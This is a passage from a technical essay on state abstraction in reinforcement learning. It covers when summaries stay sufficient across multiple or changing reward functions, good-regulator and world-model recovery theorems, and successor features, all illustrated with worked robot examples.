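
An overseer would have trouble spotting this failure on a dashboard with two gauges, one for the most delivery the robot can still achieve and one for the most cleaning. Both gauges would read 1 at s₁ and at s₂. These readings would be correct, but they wouldn't show whether the robot can achieve both maximums at once.

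In general, the best value of a mixture of objectives is never more than the same mixture of their best values, and it is less whenever no single policy is best for both objectives. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong when a system ignores this difference. They criticise a design in which several advisors each learn Q\* for their own reward, and an aggregator takes the action with the highest weighted sum. In their simplest example, the agent can stay put or go to either of two goals, which ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, going to a goal has a sum of 1. Staying put has a sum of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each advisor's estimate is calculated as if the agent will go to that advisor's goal next. The agent therefore stays put forever and earns nothing. Laroche and colleagues also observed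 this paralysis in a Pac-Man-like game when the discount factor was high.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that taking the action with the highest summed value leads to an optimal policy if each advisor estimates the value of the policy that the whole system follows, instead of the policy that would be best for its own reward. This fixes the error in adding the advisors' values, but it can't help a robot whose summary merges s₁ and s₂, because the robot gets the same input in both places and needs a different action in each.

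### One partition for both rewards

The remedy works because values under a fixed policy π do add up:

Q^π for the mixture = w × (Q^π for delivery) + (1 − w) × (Q^π for cleaning).

Q\* doesn't add up in this way, because the Q\* for delivery and the Q\* for cleaning may belong to different policies. So a summary that works for mixtures has to preserve more than Q\*.

If a partition is model-irrelevant for both rewards, it is also model-irrelevant for any weighted sum of them. For every action, merged states have the same delivery reward and the same cleaning reward, so they also have the same weighted sum. For the robot, such a partition has to separate s₁ from s₂, because they lead to rooms where the available actions have different rewards.

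The argument covers any reward computed from the two objectives' rewards at each step, such as a weighted sum or a bonus for steps that serve both objectives. It also extends to more than two objectives, including when the rewards are computed from a fixed list of features. But it doesn't cover an instruction to make the smaller of the week's two total rewards as large as possible. To follow that instruction, the robot would have to know how much of each job it had already done, which the summary may not record.

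Q^π for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the Q^π values for each reward, so a single partition that is Q^π-irrelevant for both rewards also remains Q^π-irrelevant under any weights. The two finest of Li and colleagues' five classes therefore still hold when the rewards are combined. The robot's two starting places are a counterexample for the other three.

### Two doors and a hidden bit

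It matters that this is a single partition. If one partition is model-irrelevant for delivery and another is model-irrelevant for cleaning, their common refinement may not be model-irrelevant.

The reason involves closed concepts. A concept is closed if the probabilities of its next value depend only on its present value and the action. For Markov chains, which have no actions, probability theorists call a closed summary a strong lumping. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) notes that computer scientists call the corresponding partition a bisimulation. Two concepts can each be closed on their own without being closed as a pair.

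A robot in a corridor has two objectives, delivery and cleaning. It can stay where it is and receive 0.4 on each objective, or walk to two doors. When it arrives, it sees which doors are open and can try one of them. If the door it tries is open, it receives 1 for delivering the parcel behind the left door or 1 for cleaning the dirty floor behind the right door. At every step, each door is open with probability one half, but a hidden bit determines whether the doors will match at the next step, meaning both open or both closed. A fair coin flip resets this bit at every step.

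"The left door is open" and "the right door is open" are each closed concepts, because the next value of each is a fair coin toss whatever the hidden bit is. Together with the robot's position, each concept gives a model-irrelevant summary for its own objective. The pair is not closed, because the hidden bit affects which combinations of values can come next.

| Hidden bit | Doors on arrival | Value of walking: delivery alone | Cleaning alone | Equal weights |
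|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Both open or both shut | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Differ | Exactly one open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For either job alone, the robot should always walk, because walking earns 0.5 and staying earns 0.4. With equal weights, it should walk only when the doors will differ, which earns 0.45 on average. A robot that observes both doors but not the bit has to treat the two cases alike. Walking then earns 0.375 on average, so the robot stays and gets 0.4.

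Testing the summary on delivery and then on cleaning would not reveal a problem, because the summary supports an optimal policy for each. A log of the doors would not reveal one either. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, whatever came before, so the two concepts look like a complete description of a simple random process. They satisfy a condition that *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* calls exact lumping, which guarantees that a summary behaves as a Markov chain even when it omits information that would improve predictions.

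Adding the hidden bit as a third concept solves the problem. More generally, a designer can start from the common refinement and repeatedly split any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some other group, until no such group remains. The result is closed and keeps all the original distinctions. However, it may be nearly as detailed as the full state space, and the new distinctions don't come with names.

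### Predicting outcomes instead of rewards

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* instead builds its summaries from outcomes, which are events that can affect the reward, such as stepping on a green tile or a red one. The reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, so one task might give 10 for green and −10 for red, while another gives 10 for green and −1 for red. Two states are outcome equivalent, regardless of the weights, if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of outcomes from both.

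If the outcomes are delivery and cleaning, this approach separates s₁ from s₂, because entering and then taking the best action for delivery achieves both outcomes from s₁ but only one from s₂. In a world without chance, outcome equivalence is safe under any weights. Some fixed sequence of actions is then optimal from each state, and outcome-equivalent states get the same rewards from every sequence, so they have equal Q\*. The paper's own theorem keeps the weights fixed but allows for some chance. It covers tasks that the paper calls plannable, where a sequence of actions fixed in advance does as well as a policy that reacts to events.

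The two-door task isn't plannable. A robot that decides in advance to walk and try the left door expects 0.5 deliveries whether or not the doors are going to match, and the same goes for cleaning and the right door. Outcome equivalence therefore ignores the hidden bit, and the robot loses as much as before. The paper has a similar counterexample with a single reward, which it calls a carefully constructed pathological case that may not be common in practice. An ordinary test of the summary could expose the loss in that single-reward case, but in the two-door task the loss appears only when someone tests a mixture.

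To see how much outcome equivalence can compress, the paper enumerates 660 small grid tasks. Each has six cells, one goal and at most two obstacles. Together, the tasks have 2,544 states, which reduce to 370 summary states. Most of the merging is between tasks that differ only in where the agent starts. Reaching the goal is the only outcome, so the exercise doesn't test changes in objective weights.

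The summaries are also very long. Each one records whether the agent would be at the goal after each possible sequence of up to six moves, which makes 5,460 yes-or-no predictions for a grid of six cells. A person could easily check one prediction, such as whether going left and then down reaches the goal, but could hardly read them all. Limiting the sequences to three moves leaves 84 predictions and 217 summary states, but removes the guarantee that the agent can still act optimally.

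## An agent that must be ready for any goal

Every method so far starts from some knowledge of the objectives, such as a list of them, a sample of past tasks or a set of outcomes that can affect the reward. A designer without such knowledge might want a summary that suffices for every possible reward function R(s, a), but that summary cannot merge any two states in which the agent has a choice of actions.

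The proof works backwards from values to rewards. Take any φ that merges two states, s₁ and s₂. Write down a target table Q, with a number for every state and action, in which one action is the best in s₁ and a different action is the best in s₂, without ties. The other entries can be anything. Then define the reward as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation that Q\* satisfies. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so the target table is Q\* for this reward. The two merged states have no optimal action in common, and φ is not policy-sufficient for r. The argument works for any transition probabilities, even if s₁ and s₂ behave identically.

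Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, left or right, and has two actions, stay and switch, which always work. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Room and action | Target Q | Best Q in the next room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 10 | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Left, switch | 8 | 5 | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 |
| Right, stay | 4 | 5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |
| Right, switch | 5 | 10 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

Staying in the left room forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which matches the table. The robot should stay when in the left room and switch when in the right, but it cannot do both if its summary merges the rooms. Always staying is worth 10 from the left room but −5 from the right, and always switching is worth about −0.5 from the left and −4.5 from the right.

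Nine reward functions are enough to require that all 500 states in the taxi problem be kept separate. Numbering the states in binary takes nine digits. For each digit, the construction gives a reward function under which north is the only optimal action in states where that digit is 1, and south is the only optimal action where it is 0. Any two states differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the nine reward functions requires different actions in them.

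A real taxi company would not reward its drivers this way, and more structured families of objectives, such as rewards written in a fixed list of features, can allow more states to be merged. A summary that merges no states can still be legible. The taxi's column, row, passenger location and destination distinguish all 500 states, and anyone can read them. Being ready for any goal conflicts with legibility in worlds where no short list of facts identifies the state.

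### Rewards that ignore the action

The proof relies on giving different rewards for different actions in the same state. Many objectives don't do that. For example, an objective may reward a robot for making a delivery regardless of how it steered.

If the reward depends only on the state the robot arrives in, two states with the same transition probabilities for every action have the same Q\*, because each action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. A summary can therefore merge them for every objective of this kind. For example, suppose a robot can enter a room by a red door or a blue one, and which door it used doesn't affect anything that happens next. If an objective rewards entering by the red door, the robot must tell the doors apart before it goes in, but it can forget afterwards which one it used.

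The timing of the reward affects learning. If the robot collects a state's reward when it leaves that state, the two states can differ in value even though the same actions are best in both. The merged summary still supports an optimal policy, but a Q-learner standing in front of the doors would have a single table entry for what lies behind them, so it could not learn that the red door is better. The same failure occurs in Jong and Stone's four-state example.

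Some states with different transition probabilities can also share a summary. Suppose driving forward takes the robot to the hall with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one, while reversing takes it there with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a wet one. Otherwise it ends up in the yard. On either floor, the robot should drive forward if the hall is worth more and reverse if the yard is worth more. The exact probabilities matter only for other decisions, such as whether to drive onto the wet floor.

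### What a regulator has to remember

An agent may also learn facts about the world before it learns its goal. It then has to store them, and its memory is a summary of them. The best-known claim about what such an agent needs comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same structure as) the system it regulates.

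Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the proof establishes much less. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the outcome is most predictable. They prove that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no needless randomness chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. They call this a model, although the function could just copy its input. They also assume that the regulator sees the whole state. A commenter on Wentworth's post adds that low entropy need not be good. If the streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator that does nothing makes the outcome highly predictable. Wentworth replies that any problem of maximising expected utility can be turned into one of minimising entropy if utility has an upper limit, but agrees that the original proof doesn't cover this construction.

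His repair splits the regulator's information into two rounds. In the first, the regulator receives a clue about the system and stores some information from it. In the second, it receives a message that determines which game it is playing, meaning how its actions will be rewarded. It then acts using the message and its memory, without access to the original clue.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets one of four sensor readings in the morning. After readings A, B, C and D, the probability that the laboratory floor is dirty is 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. In the afternoon the robot learns the penalty for a trip to the laboratory. The trip earns a reward of 1 if the floor is dirty and 0 if it is clean, so the robot should go when the probability that the floor is dirty is greater than the penalty.

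| Costs that may come up | What the memory must tell apart | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0.5 | A or B, from C or D | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | A or B, from C, from D | 3 |

Wentworth's proof has two halves. In the first, readings such as A and B lead to the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities for the state of the system given the clue. They pose the same problem in every game, so a memory that holds as little as possible doesn't separate them. The second half needs a rich set of games, meaning that any two different posteriors have different best actions in at least one game. A memory that merges two posteriors then causes a mistake in some game. A minimal memory therefore matches the posterior one to one. For the robot's sensor, two possible costs are enough to make a rich set.

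When the clue reveals the state exactly, each state has its own posterior, so richness means that for any two states, some objective requires different actions in the two. The proof about merging shows that unrestricted reward functions satisfy this condition.

A one-to-one match doesn't guarantee that the memory can be understood on its own. The robot could store the labels 1, 2 and 3, which mean nothing without the rule for using them. Even with the rule, we would learn only that label 2 stands for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The result also assumes that the robot plays optimally and has a reason to keep its memory small. A robot with storage to spare could keep the reading itself and so distinguish A from B. One commenter proposed applying the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as the clue and the weights as the memory. Wentworth thought this would work for most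 architectures, but that fitting the theorem's set-up to each one would take careful work.

Wentworth also proved a simpler result without the memory stage. A regulator that maximises expected utility with an imperfect view of the system, and has no needless variation in its behaviour, acts as a function of the posterior. He was unsure whether this also held for minimising entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that it does. If a regulator varies between two actions after the same observation, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one or the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so always taking one of the two actions gives entropy at least as low, and strictly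 lower unless both actions lead to the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to two observations with the same posterior.

Harwood stresses that this theorem is about behaviour. The regulator acts as if it computes the posterior, but it may contain nothing that does. A commenter objected that a room thermostat controls the temperature without modelling anything. Harwood answered that the theorem is a toy model for studying agents and was never meant to improve thermostats. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from similar cases, in which systems perform tasks with no apparent model, and treat the model as an observer's interpretation of the agent.

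The thermostat needs little information because its set of goals is not rich. If its setting is fixed, it only has to distinguish "too cold" from everything else. If it has a dial, it must measure the temperature as finely as the dial is marked. It doesn't need to measure how fast the room warms up in either case.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

How fast the room warms up is a fact about the transition probabilities P. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent with a broad enough range of multi-step goals needs such facts. They assume a finite MDP without a reward function, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal, up to some length, with probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

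Their method asks the agent to bet. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability p that driving forward from the charging point takes a robot into the hall. The experimenter offers a goal with two branches:

- press the green button, then make N attempts and reach the hall at most k times;
- press the red button, then make N attempts and reach the hall more than k times.

The first button press commits the robot to a branch. An optimal robot presses red when k is low and green once k reaches the median number of successes, so the experimenter raises k until the robot switches. If p is 0.8 and N is 10, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the probability of at most eight is 0.62, so the robot switches at k = 8. The algorithm estimates p as (k − ½)/N, which is 0.75. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

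For their general guarantee, Richens and colleagues use k/N as the estimate and prove that its error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.8 and N = 100, this is 0.04 for an optimal agent and about 0.057 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about P if its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals. For each probability, the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

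The length of the goals is essential. An agent whose goals all concern the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal. It would make the same choices on the wet and dry floors, although the probabilities differ. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent with only such goals do not bound any individual transition probability.

They tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With a depth setting of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the setting to 600 only reduced these errors to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because the remaining error came from gaps in what the agents had learned. The method worked even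 though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But each agent had been built with an explicit model of the world, which the algorithm could not access. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can extract a model, rather than whether agents built without one acquire it.

### What many goals add to one

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) recovers transition probabilities from Q-values instead of choices. Q-values for a single goal often aren't enough to determine these probabilities. In a maze with a reward at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. The Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to. The Q\*-irrelevant summary of the combination lock has the same limitation, since it mostly counts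 the turns remaining.

Q-values for more goals can help distinguish actions that have the same Q-value under one goal but lead to different places. Suppose an action can lead to places X, Y and Z, and that under one goal reaching them is worth 10, 5 and 0, counting immediate and later rewards. If the action has a Q-value of 5, it could always lead to Y, or it could lead to X and Z with equal probability. Under a second goal, reaching the three places is worth 0, 10 and 0, so the action's Q-value is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

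Each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown transition probabilities, P. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world with random transitions, the Q-values determine P if the goals give as many independent equations as there are states. If the experimenter knows that the world is deterministic, one goal is enough, as long as arriving in each state has a different value under that goal.

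The experiments often needed fewer goals. In a grid world with four rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Letcher and colleagues also trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm, using only four goals. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching target angular velocities, even though all four training goals were about the arm's position.

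A goal can depend on a variable that doesn't appear in its reward. For example, a robot arm's next position depends on its velocity, so an agent with accurate Q-values for position must account for velocity. Listing only the variables that appear in the rewards will therefore underestimate what the agent needs.

### Agents that fail, guess or cannot see

Richens and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a single failure rate holds for every goal up to the chosen length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that imperfect agents cannot satisfy this assumption at every length. For any failure rate below 1, a deterministic agent that is not optimal and acts only on its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some long enough goal.

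Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For a transition with probability p, goals of depth n and a failure rate δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, p = 0.8 and δ = 0.02, this comes to less than 0.01. However, the certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices fit it. It can audit an agent at a known bottleneck, such as the log-in step of a web task, but it cannot discover a probability that the auditor doesn't know. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that agents must have partial models of the world if they can carry out intents expressed in language. In tabletop robot tasks, partial models left fewer options to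 search through and led to higher rewards than full models.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't randomise and sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could always choose between the two branches by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, with probability p^r, and s failures in a row, with probability (1 − p)^s. Varying r and s narrows down p.

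The theorem about partial observability holds even for an agent that observes nothing, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and there is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts. Only the first decision matters, and the agent has to know p to make it well. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without finding out. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it no longer needs to know the underlying world.

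This point also applies to goals stated in readable concepts. If a robot's goals mention only a list of concepts that is closed as a whole, and the robot can get from any combination of concept values to any other, we can treat each combination as a state and apply Richens and colleagues' theorem to this smaller process. The theorem then requires the robot's policy to reflect how the concepts change, but not the details beneath them.

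### When the agent is good only on average

An agent's average performance is easier to measure than its worst-case performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the recovery theorem that limits only average regret, again using two-branch goals. Regret on a goal is the agent's shortfall in success probability, as a share of the best achievable probability.

The bound depends on a margin m, which measures how far a bet is from a coin flip. With a margin of 0.25, the better branch succeeds with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. If the agent chooses the worse branch with probability w, it succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so its regret is 0.5w/0.75, or two-thirds of w. An average regret of 0.02 therefore limits the average w on such bets to 0.03. Mistakes on bets closer to a coin flip add little regret, but these bets make up a shrinking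 share of the values of k as the number of attempts n grows.

Nayebi's bound on the average error is

t/√n + (average regret)/c + O(1/n), where c = 4m/(1 + 2m) and t = √((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)).

For m = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is √3. With an average regret of 0.02, the two main terms are:

| Attempts n | t/√n | Regret/c | Total, before the O(1/n) term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.030 | 0.203 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.047 |

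Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second. Anyone applying the bound can choose m, but even the best choice lowers the totals only to about 0.18 and 0.047. Since c is always below 1, the bound never falls below the average regret.

These errors are larger than they look because Nayebi averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and most of those transitions are impossible in a typical large world. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of states. Assigning zero to every transition would therefore give an average error of 0.05 in a world with 20 states and 0.002 in the 500-state taxi problem. With a regret of 0.02, the bound guarantees almost nothing in the first world and nothing in the second. The bound would be useful for the taxi problem only if the average regret were below 0.002.

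Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state and rely on memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a bet succeeds with probability 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. An agent whose memory merges them must bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret over the two is at least one-third, even if it randomises. Nayebi's general theorem multiplies this regret by how often such cases come up in the tests. This quantifies the second half of Wentworth's argument. An agent can merge states that need different actions, but the merger adds regret in proportion to how often the goals require telling those states apart, and none if they never do.

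Bets at even odds reveal only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi shows that different probabilities can lead to the same optimal bets, just as the cleaning robot's choices at two costs don't determine the exact probability of a dirty floor. An experimenter can estimate the probability by offering the same bet against lotteries with different chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the agent makes no mistakes, and about 0.21 if its average regret is 0.02.

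Nayebi then asks whether two capable agents must remember the same things. If both approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither memory keeps distinctions beyond those needed for bets outside the margin, then the two memories group histories in the same way and differ only in their labels. Nayebi suggests that this may help explain why capable neural networks often develop similar internal representations. But the proof assumes that neither agent stores anything extra, and large networks have room to store more. It also assumes that both agents face the same tests. For example, a cleaning robot that faces a cost of 0.5 needs two memory states, while one that faces costs of 0.5 and 0.75 needs three. Research on natural latents addresses the separate question of whether agents with different goals still arrive at common concepts.

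### From a policy to a table that people can read

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A planner could compute the best action for every goal and history in advance and store the answers in an enormous lookup table. An agent that only looked up its actions in this table would pass every test in the theorem, and an experimenter could still recover P from its choices.

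None of the theorems implies that this content must be unreadable. The recovery algorithms return a probability for each transition between states that the experimenter has listed, so the result is as legible as the list. The result's length may be the greater obstacle. For the taxi, with 500 states and six actions, the full table has 500 × 6 × 500 = 1.5 million entries, while a closed summary with three yes-or-no concepts would need at most 8 × 6 × 8 = 384.

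## Agents given rewards written in a fixed list of features

Closed concepts shorten the table of transition probabilities. If a list of concepts is closed as a whole, it is also policy-sufficient for every objective whose reward depends only on the concepts and the action. This is the strongest positive result for readable summaries.

Write c for the present values of the concepts. Because the concepts are closed, c and the action a fix the probability P(c′ | c, a) of each next combination c′. Because the objective is expressible, they also fix the reward r(c, a). Together these define a small MDP whose states are combinations of concept values, with optimal values

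q(c, a) = r(c, a) + γ Σ P(c′ | c, a) max q(c′, a′).

We assign each detailed state s the values q(φ(s), a). If we group the detailed next states by their concepts, the sum in the equation for Q\* becomes the sum above, so these values satisfy that equation in the detailed MDP. The equation has only one solution, so Q\* must equal these values. Q\* therefore depends on s only through the concepts, and an agent that sees only the concepts can pick the best action.

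The list is model-irrelevant for each of these objectives, so planning and Q-learning on it also work. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, so with six actions a designer can set 8 × 6 = 48 rewards freely without changing the list. Showing that each concept is closed does not show that the list as a whole is closed. In the corridor, each of the two doors was a closed concept, but the pair was not.

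### Wolfe and Barto's reusable models

Wolfe and Barto (2006) give an earlier version of this result in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*. They take an MDP without its reward function and choose an output function y, which reports some aspect of the state, such as a robot's location. They say that y supports a reward function if the reward depends only on y. Their reduced model must preserve y and the transition probabilities between groups of states. An agent can use this model to learn the value of any supported reward.

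The output y is usually shorter than the summary needed to predict it. One of their examples is a binary counter with the actions "add 1" and "subtract 1", where y is the third bit from the right. Every supported objective depends only on that bit, but predicting when it will flip also requires the two bits to its right, though none of the higher bits.

Wolfe and Barto also rename actions in the reduced model, which lets them group more states together. In a three-bit counter, subtracting twice from 1 (binary 001) flips the third bit, and so does adding twice to 2 (binary 010). If "towards the nearest flip" counts as a single action, these two states can share a group, and the counter's eight states shrink to four. But the agent then has to know which of the two states it is in to translate that action back into adding or subtracting. If the agent sees only the group, all eight states must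 stay separate.

The experiment used a ten-bit counter, and each action did the opposite of what the agent intended with probability 0.2. The output was the third and fourth bits. The agent faced ten tasks in a row, each with a particular setting of those two bits as its goal. Its performance dipped at the start of each of the first three or four tasks while its model grew, and after that the agent reused the same model. A rival algorithm, McCallum's UTree, built a new summary for each task from the values of states. These summaries were four or five states smaller than the agent's model, but none carried over to later tasks.

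The reusable model settled at the ideal 16 states in 99 of 100 runs and grew to 80 in the other. Wolfe and Barto explain that this can happen if the algorithm includes the tenth bit by mistake, because it then has to predict that bit too, which requires the ninth, the eighth and so on. Likewise, if someone adds a concept to a readable list, the model has to predict that concept and include whatever other features the prediction requires.

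A second test in Wolfe and Barto's *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* used three coloured blocks in four piles, with the position of one block as the output. The blocks have 120 arrangements and 64 colourings, which makes 7,680 detailed states. The ideal summary has 60 states, because colour is irrelevant and the other two blocks are interchangeable. Wolfe and Barto then made blocks of the same colour stick together, which made them harder to lift. The objectives still concerned only position, but the summary now had to record which blocks had the same colour.

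Wolfe and Barto leave open how to choose the outputs for a given range of tasks. They write that the agent will benefit if a designer can find a few outputs that support many rewards.

### A robot that looks charged

People can check that an objective is expressible by reading it. Closure is easier to overlook, because it depends on how the world works.

Suppose a robot is at a charger, three moves from a shelf. Its battery holds three units and each move uses one. The robot can drive forward or recharge. Recharging fills the battery but works only at the charger, and driving on an empty battery does nothing. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the shelf, which ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. The summary contains the robot's location and the concept "charged", which is true when the battery has two or three units.

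| Charge at the charger | Value of driving off | Value of recharging first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 units | 0 | 0.656 |

The reward is fully readable, but the summary is the same whether the robot has two units of charge or three, and it should recharge with two and leave with three. Suppose it is equally likely to start with either amount. A policy that always drives off averages 0.36, and one that always recharges never leaves. The best policy using only this summary drives off with a probability of about 0.39 at each step and averages 0.49. If the robot could see its exact charge, it would average 0.69.

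The concepts are not closed, because after the first move "charged" is still true if the robot left with three units and false if it left with two. Replacing "charged" with the number of units gives a closed list with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which suffices for every objective about location and charge.

Closure is not necessary, though. The concept "has enough charge to reach the shelf" also solves the problem, since the robot should drive when it is true and recharge when it is false. Together with location, this concept isn't closed, because when it is false, driving moves a robot with one unit left but not a robot with none. It still suffices for the shelf because the robot should recharge in either case. It doesn't suffice if the goal becomes a cupboard two moves away, because the robot should then drive with two units and recharge with one, and the concept is false in both cases.

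### Symbols that follow from a robot's skills

A designer can also work out the concepts from the skills that a robot already has. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) prove that representing each skill's precondition and image is necessary and sufficient for a robot to know whether a planned sequence of skills is certain to be executable. The precondition is the set of states where the skill works, and the image is the set of states where the robot may end up after using the skill from a given set of starting states.

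To check a plan, the robot tests whether every state it might start in satisfies the first skill's precondition. It then computes the image, tests that against the next precondition, and so on. In the battery example, the precondition of "drive to the shelf" is being at the charger with three units. A robot that knows only that it is "charged" may have two, so the plan to drive straight to the shelf fails the test. The plan "recharge, then drive to the shelf" passes because recharging always leaves three units. This plan has a value of 0.656 from either starting charge. It is safe, but it wastes a step when the battery is already full.

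Konidaris and colleagues allow for changing goals by treating each goal as one more skill, which the robot can use only in a goal state. The same symbols can then serve many goals, but not all. The simplest version assumes that each skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, which reduces planning to a search on a small graph. But the robot can plan only for goals that include every state in which some skill might end. For example, if its skill for reaching a table could leave it anywhere along the table, it cannot plan to be at the left end.

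They illustrate the benefit with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. Given suitable skills, it can plan with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it has the key and whether the lock is open. The same four facts are enough in a small grid, in a large grid and for a physical robot with cameras and joints. These symbols suffice for choosing the next skill, but the controllers inside the skills still need the detailed state to move an arm. A person may also have to name the symbols. Konidaris and colleagues' physical robot learned its symbols from sensor data, and one of them turned out to indicate that a cupboard door was open.

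### Scoring one policy on many objectives

Many methods restrict rewards further, to weighted sums of features. Let f(s, a) be a list of numbers, such as parcels delivered and floors cleaned in this step, and let the reward be f(s, a)·w, meaning each feature times its weight, added up. For a fixed policy π, the weights come out of the expectation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[f₀·w + γ f₁·w + γ² f₂·w + …] = E[f₀ + γ f₁ + γ² f₂ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

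The successor features of a policy π, written ψ^π(s, a), are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They don't depend on the reward weights w, so an agent that has learned them can score the policy on any new weights with one multiplication per feature.

This works only for a fixed policy, so finding a good policy for new weights takes another step. Generalized policy improvement keeps a library of policies. In each state, it scores each action followed by each stored policy, and takes the action from the highest-scoring pair. For example, the office robot at s₂ can stay and earn 0.75 on both objectives, or enter a room where it has time for only one job. Its library holds the best policy for delivery and the best policy for cleaning.

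| Choice at s₂ | Delivery | Cleaning | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Enter, then follow the delivery policy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Enter, then follow the cleaning policy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot stays at s₂. At s₁, one trip does both jobs, so entering scores 1 and the robot enters. This is the optimal behaviour that the merged summary ruled out, and the robot achieves it because its successor features differ between the two places.

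The resulting policy is always at least as good as the best one in the library, but it may not be optimal. Suppose the room after s₂ also offered a compromise job worth 0.8 on each objective. Neither specialist would choose it, so the robot would still score entering at 0.5 and stay outside. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total loss by the sum of three terms: the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights in the library, the mismatch between the reward and the features, and the error in the learned ψ. Universal successor features, which train one network on a whole range of weights, remove the first term but may increase the third.

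The misfit can be serious even when the reward is expressible. Suppose the features are "parcel delivered" and "floor clean", each 0 or 1, and the owner wants a reward of 1 only when both are true. No weighted sum of the two features gives this reward. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the best least-squares fit gives each feature a weight of 1/3. A robot using these weights scores finishing one job for certain at 0.33, and a 40% chance of finishing both (otherwise neither) at 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27. It therefore chooses the single job, which earns 0 under the owner's reward. Adding "both are true" as a feature fixes this case, but covering every expressible objective with k yes-or-no concepts can take a separate feature for each of the 2^k combinations, even if the reward ignores the action.

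### Acting on a new reward without further training

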